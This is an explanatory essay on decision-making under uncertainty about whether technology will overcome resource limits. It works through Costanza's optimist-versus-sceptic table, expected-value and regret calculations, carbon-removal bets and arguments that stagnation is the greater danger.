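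The modelled society can also survive if it changes course late. In one run, people cut their extraction rate from 2.5 to 1.4 shortly before collapse. Nature recovered, but the population still died out because it kept consuming too much. When people also cut their consumption at the same time, they survived, but they would not have if they had started slightly later. HANDY has no measured time scale, so it can't be used to estimate how many years a real society would have.

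People in the HANDY model can consume more when reserves are plentiful, but the rules for extraction and consumption stay the same unless the modeller changes them. They don't develop substitutes, such as solar panels, when fuel runs short. A larger stock can therefore delay collapse but can't provide the main benefit optimists expect from it, which is time to find a replacement.

### Technology that changes nothing

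Technology plays an even smaller role in another set of simulations, which covers recovery as well as collapse. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, April 2026) reports simulations of ten possible futures for civilisation over 1,000 years, with 200 runs of each. Each year, technology grows by a fixed amount and resources shrink by a fixed amount. Civilisation collapses when resources run out or a random disaster strikes, then restarts after a dormant period with part of its original stock.

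Seven of the ten futures collapsed in every run. Civilisation was active for 38% to 100% of the time, depending on the future. The results depended most on how quickly people used up resources and on what fraction of the stock was available after a collapse, except in one future where random disasters mattered more. Small changes in either quantity sometimes made a large difference.

The time to first collapse is often roughly the starting stock of resources divided by the amount used each year. In the future called "Deus Ex Machina", which is about aggressive technological expansion, civilisation starts with 900 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it should run out after about 692 years. The average in the simulations was 689. In the "Golden Age", civilisation never collapses, because Blanco and colleagues set both its resource use and its risk of disaster to zero. They say they chose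 most of these values to fit the stories behind the ten futures and did not measure them.

In these simulations, technology doesn't reduce the amount of resources that people use, add to the stock or speed up its recovery. Blanco and colleagues found that the share of technology that survives a collapse had almost no effect on any outcome, as one would expect if technology does nothing in the model. They acknowledge that nuclear fusion or asteroid mining could enlarge the stock, and suggest linking technology to the stock in future work. Without that link, their finding that resource use matters so much is not evidence that technology matters little.

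## The argument that relying on future technology is a risky bet

Models of overshoot give very different results depending on what modellers assume about technology, and the data so far can't show which assumption is right. Robert Costanza thinks that societies can choose a policy without knowing which is right. He says people should compare what happens if each assumption turns out to be wrong, instead of arguing about who is right. He first made this argument in 1989 and developed it in 1993 and 2000.

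### Costanza's table

A society that follows the optimist policy acts as though technology will overcome resource limits. It uses resources freely and trusts that replacements will turn up. A society that follows the sceptic policy acts as though technology won't overcome them, and starts conserving now. Costanza combined these policies with the two ways the world could turn out:

| | Technology overcomes the limits | Technology falls short |
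|---|---|---|
| Optimist policy | High | Disaster |
| Sceptic policy | Moderate | Sustainable |

Relying on future technology ends in disaster if the technology falls short, because by then people would have irreversibly damaged the natural systems they depend on, and technical fixes would come too late. If a society is cautious and the optimists turn out to be right, it only grows more slowly than it could have.

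The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody knows whether technology will overcome the limits, or how likely it is to.
2. Society cannot repeat the choice. Someone who makes hundreds of small bets can cover the losses with the winnings, but people have only one planet to bet.
3. A disaster would be irreversible.
4. In such a situation, society should avoid the worst case.

The fourth premise leads to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of the optimist policy is "Disaster". In 1993 Costanza took the worst outcome of the sceptic policy to be "Sustainable", which is better, so he concluded that society should follow the sceptic policy, at least until someone can show that the optimists are right.

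In *Visions of Alternative (Unpredictable) Futures and Their Use in Policy Analysis*, Costanza (2000) turned the four outcomes into stories told from the year 2100. In "Star Trek", the High outcome, a cheap form of nuclear fusion arrives just in time and half of humanity lives in space. In "Mad Max", the Disaster outcome, oil runs short, nothing cheap replaces it, and most people live in abandoned buildings or makeshift shelters. In "Big Government", the Moderate outcome, regulators move slowly on fusion. In "Ecotopia", the Sustainable outcome, people live in small villages and work 20 hours a week or less.

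Costanza asked 418 people in the United States and Sweden how much they would like to live in each world, on a scale from −10 to +10. On average they gave Ecotopia +5.8, Star Trek +2.5, Big Government +1.0 and Mad Max −8.1. Big Government therefore replaced Ecotopia as the worst outcome of the sceptic policy, but it was still rated far above Mad Max, so the sceptic policy remained the maximin choice.

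Costanza calls the survey unscientific, and 260 of the 418 respondents were attending a speech at one college in Iowa. The ratings also probably reflect the stories more than the policies, because the stories differ in ways that have little to do with technology. Mad Max, for example, includes an airborne form of Ebola that kills almost a quarter of humanity, which would lower anyone's score for it.

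### How likely would success have to be?

Maximin ignores probabilities. Most economists would instead compare the average result of each policy, weighting every outcome by its probability. Suppose High is worth 100, Moderate 60, Sustainable 50 and Disaster 0, and p is the chance that technology will overcome the limits. The averages, or expected values, are

optimist policy = 100p + 0(1 − p)

sceptic policy = 60p + 50(1 − p)

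The optimist policy comes out ahead once p exceeds about 56%. If Disaster is worth −1,000 instead of 0, p has to exceed about 96%. More generally, the optimist policy has the higher expected value if

chance that technology falls short < gain ÷ (gain + loss)

Compared with the alternative, the optimist policy gains 40 (100 − 60) if technology succeeds and loses 50 minus the value of Disaster if technology falls short.

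| Value of Disaster | Loss | Highest acceptable chance that technology falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 44% |
| −100 | 150 | 21% |
| −1,000 | 1,050 | 3.7% |
| −10,000 | 10,050 | 0.4% |

Using the survey scores, the optimist policy gains only 1.5 if technology succeeds and loses 13.9 if it fails, so it is worth following only if the chance of failure is below about 10%.

One can arrive at a figure like −1,000 by adding up losses across generations. Suppose a disaster leaves each generation 50 units worse off than a sustainable society would be, and recovery takes 21 generations. The total loss is 1,050. Suppose also that a cautious society finds out within one generation that the optimists were right and changes course, so it misses a gain of 40 only once. The 96% threshold comes from weighing the many generations of loss against this single missed gain.

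If caution were as hard to undo as disaster, all 21 generations would miss the gain of 40, and the threshold would fall back to 56%. The higher threshold therefore depends on Costanza's claim that the sceptic policy lets a society change course later. He argues that a Big Government society could easily move to Star Trek once somebody had perfected fusion, whereas a Mad Max society could not build Ecotopia because it would no longer have the infrastructure. The first argument is less convincing than the second, because a society that has spent decades training fewer engineers and closing laboratories can't switch to rapid progress whenever it wants to.

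### Regret and a middle course

Another rule for people who don't know the probabilities is minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between the result someone gets and the best they could have had in the world as it turned out. With Disaster at 0, the optimist policy's largest regret is 50, if technology falls short. The sceptic policy's largest regret is 40, from missing the High outcome. The rule therefore narrowly favours the sceptic policy. If High were worth 115 instead of 100, it would favour the optimist policy, while maximin would still favour the sceptic one.

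Costanza's table and these calculations leave out any policy between the two extremes. The next table adds one, using invented values, in which a society invests heavily in new technology but avoids commitments it could survive only with that technology.

| Policy | Technology succeeds | Technology falls short | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Mixed | 85 | 30 | 20 |
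| Sceptic | 60 | 50 | 40 |

The sceptic policy, whose worst result is 50, is still the best under maximin, but the mixed policy is now the best under minimax regret. The mixed policy also has the highest expected value if the chance of success is between 44% and 67%. If Disaster is worth −1,000, the upper limit rises to almost 99%, so nearly anyone who is unsure of success should prefer the mixed policy to the optimist one.

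A compromise doesn't always produce a middling result. The town with the shrinking aquifer could put money into desalination and allow only as many new houses as rainfall can supply. If desalination never becomes available, the town has wasted some money but still has water. It could also compromise by building half of the large estate. If half the estate needs more water than the rain provides, the wells still run dry, just a few years later than they would with the full estate. The 30 in the table is realistic only if the mixed policy keeps the society from using more than its resources can sustain.

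### Should society plan for the worst case?

The best-known objection to maximin comes from the economist John Harsanyi. The philosopher John Rawls had argued that people who didn't know what position they would occupy in society would follow maximin and choose rules that favour the worst off. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone following it would have to keep a tedious, badly paid job in New York rather than fly to a much better one in Chicago, because the plane might crash. He recommended maximising expected utility instead.

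Costanza could fairly reply that airlines have accident statistics, while nobody has statistics on civilisations that bet on future technology. But maximin can give strange answers even without statistics. If the worst outcome of the optimist policy were 49 and the best were a million, the sceptic policy would still be the maximin choice, because its worst outcome is 50. And if the sceptic policy could also end in disaster, as some defenders of progress argue, it might not be the maximin choice.

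Rawls did not recommend maximin for every decision either. He thought it suited cases where people have little idea of the probabilities, the alternatives could have unacceptable results, and people care little about gaining more than the minimum it guarantees. The possible collapse of industrial society arguably meets the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because a family in rural Chad with no electricity could care a great deal whether the world ends up with "High" or "Moderate", even if a comfortable Swede may not.

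Costanza does not need maximin, because expected value also favours caution if a disaster is bad enough and lasts long enough, unless success is nearly certain. His argument is stronger in this form because it no longer depends on a rule that would also forbid flying. But it applies to fewer cases. A shortage of tin would be a nuisance, with a loss much closer to 50 than to 1,050, so relying on substitutes for tin is a reasonable bet. The argument can also be abused, because anyone can justify caution by assuming a large enough disaster. If failure is valued at −10,000, even a 1% chance of it rules out the optimist policy, so people need evidence of how bad failure would be as well as how likely it is.

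### Are the probabilities really unknown?

Costanza (2019), in *Science, Uncertainty, and Society*, distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities, from true uncertainty, where they don't. Insurers can price car insurance because so many accidents have happened. But nobody can say how likely someone is to get cancer from living near a dump for a newly synthesised toxic chemical. Costanza thinks most important policy issues involve true uncertainty, though he treats the difference between risk and uncertainty as one of degree.

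People know something about the odds for particular technologies, which are much better for replacing coal power than for replacing phosphorus in crops. In 2000, Costanza conceded that the probabilities may be partly known, in which case the outcomes should be weighted by them. He thought this would count against the optimists, because their "Star Trek" scenario depends entirely on the discovery of a cheap, unlimited source of energy. He compared relying on that discovery to jumping off a skyscraper in the hope of inventing a parachute on the way down.

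A rough estimate of the chance of success may be enough to make a decision. Suppose both sides agree that it is between 60% and 90%. Anywhere in that range, the optimist policy has the higher expected value if Disaster is worth 0, but the sceptic policy does if Disaster is worth −1,000. The two sides could therefore agree completely about technology and still disagree about policy, because they have different views of how bad a failure would be and how long it would last.

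### More than one choice, and more than two worlds

Technology may succeed only partly. It might overcome a shortage of copper but not of fresh water, or it might work but arrive twenty years late. Costanza described society's choice as a game that can be played only once, but he added in the same article that the decision is not once-and-for-all, because people learn as they go. Both can be true, because some decisions are easier to reverse than others. A town can change its research budget every year, but it can't easily move a family out of a house once they have settled there. The premise that society cannot repeat the choice applies to steps that are hard to reverse, and these deserve far more caution than the rest.

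Costanza also argued in 1993 that people should assume there are limits until someone shows otherwise, which would shift the burden of proof to technological optimists. Taken literally, this rule would make the sceptic policy permanent, because nobody could ever show that technology will overcome every limit. The rule is more workable if applied to one technology at a time. For example, the town could require two years of successful desalination before it approves the estate.

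His 2019 article describes a way to act on the worst case without deciding who is right. A company whose activity might do serious harm would first post an assurance bond, a deposit large enough to cover the worst possible damage. It would get the money back with interest if it could show the damage was smaller. At present, companies often pay late and only in part. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, lawsuits over punitive damages lasted almost two decades, until the US Supreme Court cut the award from $2.5 billion to about $500 million in 2008.

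A bond would give oil companies a strong reason to prevent spills. It would work less well for the dangers that worry Costanza most, because no company could put up enough money to cover the damage if a civilisation collapsed, and there might be nobody left to compensate.

### Does doubt prevent invention?

Costanza reports an objection from the optimists, who say that a better future will never arrive unless people believe in it and act accordingly. For example, nobody will build a fusion reactor if investors think fusion is hopeless. The table leaves this out because it is based on the assumption that people's choice of policy doesn't affect the state of the world.

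If nobody tries to develop the technology under the sceptic policy, it has no chance of success and the policy is always worth 50. With Disaster at −1,000, the optimist policy then needs a chance of success above about 95.5%, only slightly less than the 96.3% needed otherwise. Effort may also raise the actual chance. If it rises from 30% to 70%, the optimist policy becomes clearly better when Disaster is worth 0, but 70% is still far too low when Disaster is worth −1,000.

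The objection works best against sceptics who want to spend less on research. Costanza says his sceptics are not against technology, and in Big Government high taxes on fossil fuels encourage inventors to work on renewable energy. A government can also pay for research into a technique without making plans that depend on it. For example, fusion researchers need money and equipment, but they don't need other people to burn oil on the assumption that fusion will succeed.

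### When a substitute may arrive at any time

In 1974 the economists Dasgupta and Heal asked how fast a planner should use up a resource if a backstop technology, one that could replace the resource, might arrive on some unknown date. They showed that if the technology would make the remaining stock worthless, the planner should add the yearly chance of its arrival to the discount rate, the rate at which the planner gives less weight to welfare in later years. The chance of a replacement weakens the case for leaving oil in the ground, because later generations may not need it.

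A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people live off a stock of oil that costs nothing to extract, and that cutting their use by a tenth always hurts equally, however much they have been using. A planner who discounts welfare by 1% a year and expects no substitute would use 1% of the remaining oil each year. If there is a 4% chance each year that a substitute will arrive, the planner would use 5% instead.

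| Years from now | Chance that no substitute has arrived | Yearly use if planning on a 4% chance | Yearly use if expecting no substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0% of the original stock | 1.0% |
| 20 | 45% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 40 | 20% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 60 | 9% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The faster plan provides more oil for the first 40 years, and there is an 80% chance that the substitute will have arrived by then. But if it still hasn't arrived after 60 years, people have to live on less than half as much oil as the cautious plan would have left them. Even the faster plan never uses up the stock, because the planner always allows for a longer wait. A known chance of a substitute therefore justifies using the resource faster, but not as fast as if the substitute were certain.

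However, this version assumes that people can adapt to however little oil they have. Suppose instead that society breaks down if it uses less than 1% of the original stock in any year. People who follow the faster plan reach that minimum after 32 years and can then continue at it for another 20. They have about a 12% chance of running out before a substitute arrives. If they had used only the minimum from the beginning, the oil would have lasted a century, and that chance would have been about 2%.

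Dasgupta and Heal's planner can't influence when the substitute arrives, but real societies can pay for research. If research doubled the yearly chance of arrival to 8%, people on the faster plan would have less than a 2% chance of running out before the substitute came. In this example, research reduces the danger about as much as conservation does, and doing both reduces it to a tiny fraction of 1%. But nobody can observe the yearly chance, and people who assume it is 4% when it is really 1% have about a 59% chance of running out before the substitute arrives.

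### A real bet: removing carbon later

Climate policy already includes a bet on future technology. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set the goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C and trying for 1.5 °C. To work out how, they used integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate to calculate the cheapest way to meet a target. Anderson and Peters (2016), in *The trouble with negative emissions*, pointed out that most of the resulting pathways depended on removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century.

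"The Trouble with Negative Emissions" (2016) examined 76 pathways that had at least a 66% chance of keeping warming below 2 °C. These allowed people to emit between 600 and 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2016 until temperatures peaked, when actual emissions were about 40 billion tonnes a year. Many pathways also relied on removing about as much carbon dioxide from the air as this whole remaining budget. The main method was to grow crops or trees, burn them for energy, capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground. This typically required land one to two times the area of India. Only one large demonstration plant existed in 2016, yet many pathways assumed widespread use of the method as early as 2030.

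Anderson and Peters explain that the models favour removal because they are built on perfect knowledge of future technology and give less weight to later costs. Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide will cost $300 in 50 years. At a discount rate of 5%, that counts as only about $26 today, so it looks cheaper than spending $50 now to avoid the emission. This calculation leaves out the chance that removal will fail. Anderson and Peters called the reliance on it an "unjust and high-stakes gamble", because poor communities that emit little would suffer most if it failed. Costanza's table has only one player, society, so it cannot show that some people may gain from a bet while others bear the losses.

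In a letter reprinted in Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016), Klaus Lackner, a physicist who works on capturing carbon from the air, and several colleagues objected that throwing a life-preserver to a drowning person isn't a gamble, even if it may not work. They saw no evidence that faith in carbon removal had delayed emission cuts, and argued that countries had failed to cut because each hoped that others would do the work. Anderson and Peters replied that governments were letting someone jump into a raging torrent on the promise of a rescue technology that did not yet exist. They noted that pathways without this kind of removal involve burning considerably less fossil fuel.

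The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Lackner is right that developing carbon removal makes people safer, and Anderson and Peters agreed that research should continue but objected to basing emission plans on removal. But models project more fossil fuel use when removal is available because they are designed to find the cheapest pathway, and this doesn't prove that real governments cut emissions less for the same reason.

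Ten years later, removal was far behind what the pathways needed. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) put the total at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, or about 5% of emissions. Forests and other long-established methods accounted for 99.9% of it. New methods, such as burning crops and storing the carbon, removed only about 2 million tonnes.

| Type of removal and year | Planned or pledged, tonnes a year | Needed in the most ambitious 1.5 °C pathways, tonnes a year |
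|---|---|---|
| New methods, 2030 | 8.4 million | 70 million |
| All methods, 2035 | 2.7 billion | 3.9 billion |
| All methods, 2050 | 3.6 billion | 8.8 billion |

The figure of 8.4 million tonnes is based on companies finishing every project now under construction, but in recent years they have built only 20% of the capacity they planned. New methods have been growing by 40% a year. At that rate they would reach about 11 million tonnes in 2030, and they would have to double every year to reach 70 million. If growth of 40% a year lasted until 2050, it would more than meet the need that year, but few industries have grown that fast for a quarter of a century.

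The optimists' point about belief applies strongly to carbon removal. Companies build removal plants only if they expect someone to pay, and few people want to buy removal for its own sake. Edwards and colleagues report that one company, Microsoft, bought 82% of the credits for new removal methods, and that the United States has been dismantling its climate policies. Terra Daily's *Carbon dioxide removal slow to take off, alarming scientists* quotes the economist Massimo Tavoni, who said in June 2026 that interest was "much less than just two or three years ago". A government could improve companies' expectations by promising to buy removal, without counting on that removal when it decides how much to cut emissions.

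The world has become more dependent on this bet. Emissions since 2016 have used up roughly 400 billion tonnes of the carbon budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that scientists expect warming to pass 1.5 °C within the coming decade, so the target can be met by 2100 only by removing carbon to bring temperatures back down. Schumer (2026), in *What Are Net-Negative Emissions?*, likewise writes that even reaching net zero by mid-century, when people would remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit, is no longer enough to ensure the 1.5 °C goal.

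According to Carbon Brief, delaying ambitious emission cuts by another ten years would require at least 150 billion tonnes of extra carbon removal. At $200 a tonne, that would cost $30 trillion, or about a quarter of a year's world output. Faster cuts would still reduce reliance on future removal, since emission cuts account for at least 80% of the effort to reach net zero in the pathways Edwards and colleagues describe. But the sceptics' policy of doing without large-scale removal can no longer meet the 1.5 °C target.

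### Lasting risk or one generation's sacrifice

In Costanza's table, caution requires fairly little sacrifice. *A thought experiment on sustainable management of the Earth system* (Heitzig, Barfuss and Donges, 2018) describes a harder case, in which escaping the danger means certain suffering for some people. A small tribe lives on an island and eats the fruit of one great tree. A storm may someday blow the tree down, as happened to a second tree a generation ago, and everyone after that would have to live on grass forever. The tribe could instead cut the tree down and build a boat to reach a rich, empty land. The voyage would last a generation, and the people living through it would suffer badly and never see the new land, but all their descendants would be safe.

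Each generation can leave or stay. If it stays, the next generation faces the same choice, unless a storm has destroyed the tree. With a 5% chance of this per generation, the tree is more likely than not to be gone within 14 generations, and if nobody ever leaves, it will certainly fall eventually. An earlier paper, *Topology of sustainable management in the Earth system* (Heitzig and colleagues, 2016), described this kind of dilemma as one between "eventual safety" and "uninterrupted desirability".

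Under maximin, whether the tribe should leave depends on what counts as an outcome. If we compare the worst-off generation under each choice, the choices are equally bad, since some generation suffers either way. If we compare whole histories, the tribe should leave, because endless misery is worse than one bad generation. Costanza's argument avoids this problem only because nobody in his table suffers badly under the sceptic policy.

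Expected value gives an answer, but it depends heavily on discounting. Suppose a good life counts as 1 and a miserable one as 0, and the tribe gives each generation's welfare d times the weight of the one before. Leaving is better if

1 ÷ (1 − d) − d > 1 ÷ (1 − sd)

where s is the chance that the tree survives each generation. If a generation lasts 30 years, this gives the following limits:

| Chance per generation that the tree falls | Generations of good life if nobody leaves, on average | Leave if the yearly discount rate is below |
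|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1.7% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.3% |

In well-known studies of climate policy, the economist Nicholas Stern discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year, and William Nordhaus by 1.5%. If the chance of losing the tree is 5%, building the boat is the better choice at Stern's rate, and staying is better at Nordhaus's.

Heitzig and colleagues found that aversion to risk also favours leaving. Aversion to inequality between generations can favour staying, because the voyage would make a single generation miserable. In one of their examples, the best plan is to wait five generations and then leave. But every later generation would make the same calculation and also want to wait five generations, so the tribe would never leave. In the same way, a society that always plans to make its sacrifice a little later may never make it.

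Heitzig and colleagues propose a theory of responsibility under which every generation that stays is fully responsible for the eventual collapse, and can't excuse itself by hoping that its children will leave. However, if a generation decides to leave, its children are the ones who suffer, because they make the voyage while it enjoys the tree for the rest of its life. When the researchers asked two practising Buddhists what to do, both said at once that Buddhism gave a clear answer, but one argued for staying and the other for leaving.

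The thought experiment exaggerates the cost of caution in climate policy. Even the high estimate that Biteau cites for replacing fossil fuels is about 5% of world output, which would be far less severe than a generation of misery. The thought experiment also leaves out invention, because nobody on the island ever learns to plant another tree. Suppose that each generation has a 5% chance of losing the tree and a 5% chance of finding a way to grow more. If the tribe stays, it has an even chance of becoming safe without the voyage. If the chance of discovery is 45% per generation, the chance of eventual collapse falls to 10%.

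## The argument that halting progress is the greater danger

Some advocates of faster progress think Costanza is wrong to treat the sceptic policy as safe. In his table, a society that follows it gives up some growth but never risks ruin. The advocates argue that if technological progress stops or nearly stops for a long time, which they call stagnation, a society living on finite stocks will use them up before it has learned to do without them.

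### Civilisations that lost momentum

*Why safety is not safe* (2009), an essay by rwallace on the forum LessWrong, opens in the year 3009. A librarian travelling by horse and cart has read in a rare old book about people who hoped to build cities in the sky. He tries to find out what became of them, but he finds no trace of a war or plague and dies forty years later without an answer. Humanity never regains its old abilities and eventually dies out.

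The argument behind the story has four premises:

1. Civilisations have lost momentum for reasons that historians still understand poorly.
2. When one faltered, another carried on.
3. A global civilisation has no outside, so nobody would be left to carry on.
4. The chance to advance may not return.

rwallace concludes that people should develop technology as fast as they can, until they can settle other planets and so create a new outside. He thinks people overlook the danger because they can easily picture a bomb but not a slow decline.

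rwallace's main example is China. In the early fifteenth century, Admiral Zheng He's fleets reached East Africa in ships that were arguably better than anything in Europe, but by the sixteenth century the fleets were gone. The immediate cause was political, but historians disagree about the deeper ones. He also mentions Argentina, whose prospects in the early twentieth century looked much like those of the United States.

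Neither China nor Argentina collapsed. China remained a large and complex state, and its population more than doubled between 1500 and 1800. Argentines are much richer than they were in 1900, although they have fallen behind Americans. The first premise also weakens the conclusion, because if nobody knows why China lost momentum, nobody can say that burning less coal would have the same effect, or that hurrying would prevent it.

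The medieval Islamic world is a better case, because science slowed down there. The philosopher William MacAskill, in the notes to *What We Owe the Future* (2022), dates the start of a marked slowdown to some point between 1200 and 1400, though scholars disagree about the timing. In the eighteenth century, Ottoman presses printed about 50,000 books, compared with about a billion from European presses. In Patel's interview *Will MacAskill*, he mentions an explanation that doesn't involve saving resources, which is that political changes had begun to reward theology over science.

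The third premise has become more plausible as countries have come to depend on the same suppliers and methods. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey told the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business that both the United States and China may be heading for stagnation. But MacAskill doubts that a halt would be permanent. He told Patel that if thousands of societies stagnated and only one grew, that one would eventually make up the whole economy. He worries more about what could happen before growth resumes.

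### Standing still on a finite stock

Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* recounts MacAskill's comparison of civilisation to a climber on a sheer cliff. If the climber stops, he will tire and fall, but if he keeps going he can reach the safety of the summit. A Happier World, a video series that summarises MacAskill's book, gives the example of a world stuck with 1920s technology, which would have run out of fossil fuels and collapsed.

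Running out of coal with 1920s technology could have taken a long time. In the 1920s people burned roughly 1.4 billion tonnes of coal a year, and today's proven reserves are about a trillion tonnes, enough for some 700 years at that rate. Miners with 1920s equipment could not have reached all of it, and a growing population would have burned it faster. Still, the example illustrates a danger that develops over centuries.

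It also assumes that people stop developing new techniques and keep burning coal. A society could instead keep its current techniques but live on renewable flows, as people do in Costanza's Ecotopia. With today's techniques, that would be difficult for eight billion people. MacAskill's notes to *What We Owe the Future* class 27% of emissions as hard to eliminate, including those from making steel and cement. In most of the models he cites, controllable low-carbon plants must also supply at least a fifth of electricity, to cover times without enough wind or sun. Batteries have become much cheaper since he wrote, but even the society the sceptics propose would need some further invention.

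MacAskill's other reason for fearing stagnation has little to do with resources. People can already build nuclear weapons and engineer germs, and have no reliable defence against either. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a blogger's review of the book, compares staying at this level of technology for millennia to buying many lottery tickets for world destruction. A 1% chance of catastrophe per century adds up to almost 10% over a thousand years. MacAskill adds that people who came out of stagnation would still face all the dangers of later technologies. That is true only if they had learned nothing during it. A society that spent two centuries improving its defences against disease would be better prepared for the next advance in biology.

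He expects progress to slow because research is getting harder and the world's population will probably shrink later this century, though he says a world with AI as capable as people would not stagnate.

### The table with stagnation added

If caution can lead to stagnation, and stagnation to disaster, Costanza's table looks like this:

| | Technology overcomes the limits | Technology falls short |
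|---|---|---|
| Optimist policy | High | Disaster |
| Sceptic policy | Moderate, or Disaster through stagnation | Sustainable, or Disaster through stagnation |

Both policies now have the same worst outcome, so maximin no longer favours either. Choosing between them requires thinking about probabilities.

With the earlier values (High 100, Moderate 60, Sustainable 50 and Disaster −1,000), suppose there is a 90% chance that the optimists are right. The optimist policy is then worth −10 on average. If q is the chance that caution leads to disaster through stagnation, the sceptic policy is worth

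59(1 − q) − 1,000q = 59 − 1,059q

This falls below −10 once q exceeds about 6.5%. The next table gives the same threshold for other assumptions.

| Chance that technology overcomes the limits | Stagnation risk that reverses the ranking, if Disaster is −1,000 | The same, if Disaster is −10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 80% | 17% | 20% |
| 90% | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| 95% | 1.4% | 4.6% |

As Disaster gets worse, the threshold approaches the chance that technology falls short. If Disaster is bad enough, the choice depends on which policy is less likely to cause it.

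Only the extra risk from caution belongs in q, because a society that uses resources freely could stagnate too. An extra risk of about 0.7% per century for a thousand years would be enough to raise q to 6.5%. The calculation shows that sceptics can't assume caution is safe, but it can't show that caution is the more dangerous policy, because nobody has measured the extra risk.

A mixed policy, which invests heavily in technology without depending on it, was worth 85 if technology succeeds and 30 if it falls short. Its average here is 79.5, so it beats the optimist policy unless its stagnation risk exceeds about 8%. That risk should be lower than the sceptic policy's, because the mixed policy funds more research.

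### Does restraint slow invention?

*Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people who assume that if technology stays the same, society will too. The post is mostly about AI, but its clearest example is nuclear power. Opponents of nuclear power weren't campaigning for coal, but demand for electricity kept growing, so delaying nuclear plants meant burning more of it. The post calls the choice between stasis and progress a "risk-risk tradeoff", and accepts that stasis isn't necessarily more dangerous. A reader who had worked in nuclear regulation replied that public opposition was partly why the industry had become so safe.

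The nuclear example shows what can happen when people block a technique and let demand grow. Costanza's sceptics want to limit resource use and keep inventing, which is nearly the opposite, so the example is a poor argument against their kind of restraint.

Limits on a resource can also direct invention towards saving it. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez notes that Europeans ran vehicles on gas made from wood during the fuel shortages of the world wars. The European Union began charging companies for carbon emissions in 2005. Economists found that the companies it charged filed about 10% more patents for low-carbon technology than similar companies it didn't charge, and no fewer patents for other things.

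Restraint could still slow invention by making a society poorer. Suppose one economy grows by 2% a year and spends 3% of its income on research, while a more cautious one grows by 1%. After 50 years, the cautious society would have to spend 4.9% of its income to match the other's research budget. It could afford that, but its voters might refuse to spend so much on research.

In a passage quoted in Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022), MacAskill argues that a stagnant world would have much less economic reason to encourage critical thinking and science, and might come to favour hierarchy and conformity. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* objects that "stagnation" is a misleading word for any society without economic growth. The objection is fair, since output can stay level while medicine and materials improve. But MacAskill's political worry would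 still apply if incomes stayed level, because people who can no longer all become richer may fight harder over what there is.

Suppose a stock of some resource will last 50 years, and each year there is a 2% chance that someone finds a substitute. The chance of running out before then is 36%. Halving consumption would make the stock last 100 years and cut that chance to 13%. But if it also halved the yearly chance of finding a substitute, the chance of running out first would be 37%, no lower than before. In this example, restraint helps only if it slows invention by less than it slows depletion.

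### A cliff with no summit

In MacAskill's analogy, the climber has a summit to reach, but technology may not have one. The Consilience Project argues that new techniques have cascading side effects, which become more serious as technology gets more powerful. MacAskill also recognises the danger, and in RealClearHistory's *Is Humanity Just Beginning?* (2022) he calls humanity's ability to end itself the most profound development of the past century. Progress in biology made engineered pandemics possible, but it may also provide the vaccines to stop them.

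Suppose further progress carries a 1% risk of catastrophe per decade for 50 years, after which good defences remove the danger. The total risk is about 5%. If halting progress carries a risk of 0.2% per decade, the total would pass 5% after about 250 years, so continuing is safer over the long run. But if new technologies keep the risk at 1% per decade indefinitely, halting progress is always safer.

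A society can speed up the technologies that relieve shortages without speeding up every technology. Astral Codex Ten argues that faster progress helps only if people speed up good technologies and not bad ones, and that nobody can ever be sure which they are speeding up. This is too pessimistic about technologies that relieve shortages. A cheaper way to recover phosphorus from sewage could have unwelcome side effects, but it is very unlikely to kill billions of people, whereas an engineered virus might.

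### Necessary or sufficient

Even if the stagnation argument is entirely right, it establishes only that progress is necessary to prevent collapse, not that it will be sufficient.

Suppose the town with the shrinking aquifer has a 30% chance of getting cheap desalination with research and no chance without it. The research is worthwhile, but approving an estate that needs desalinated water would still be reckless. A society's need for a technique is a good reason to work on it, but only evidence about the technique itself can justify relying on it.

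Advocates of progress sometimes acknowledge that it is uncertain. Roots of Progress, a newsletter that promotes progress, applies to technology the usual warning to investors that past performance does not guarantee future results. If progress is necessary but uncertain, the case for conserving resources is also stronger, because making them last longer gives inventors more time. rwallace's advice to advance as fast as possible could be self-defeating if advancing faster meant that a society used up its resources sooner.

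### How long would recovery take?

Both sides' calculations depend on how long a disaster lasts. The value of −1,000 is based on a disaster lasting 21 generations. Rodriguez estimated that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years on pessimistic assumptions. The next table uses the earlier loss of 50 per generation, with 30-year generations. The last column shows the highest chance of failure at which the optimist policy still has the higher expected value, ignoring stagnation.

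| Time to recover | Total loss | Highest acceptable chance that technology falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 167 | 19% |
| 1,000 years | 1,667 | 2.3% |
| 3,700 years | 6,167 | 0.6% |
| 33,000 years | 55,000 | 0.07% |

These figures leave out the people who would die in the collapse, so even the first row makes the bet look better than it is.

Rodriguez considered a severe case in which survivors' descendants had gone back to hunting and gathering. She expected farming to return quickly, because people had invented it independently in several regions once the climate settled about 11,700 years ago. Whether industry would return is harder to judge because it has arisen only once. British techniques spread too fast for anyone else to invent them separately, so the single case doesn't show that industrial revolutions are rare. Song China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered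 textile machines before its growth stalled in the thirteenth century, and historians disagree about how close it came to industrializing.

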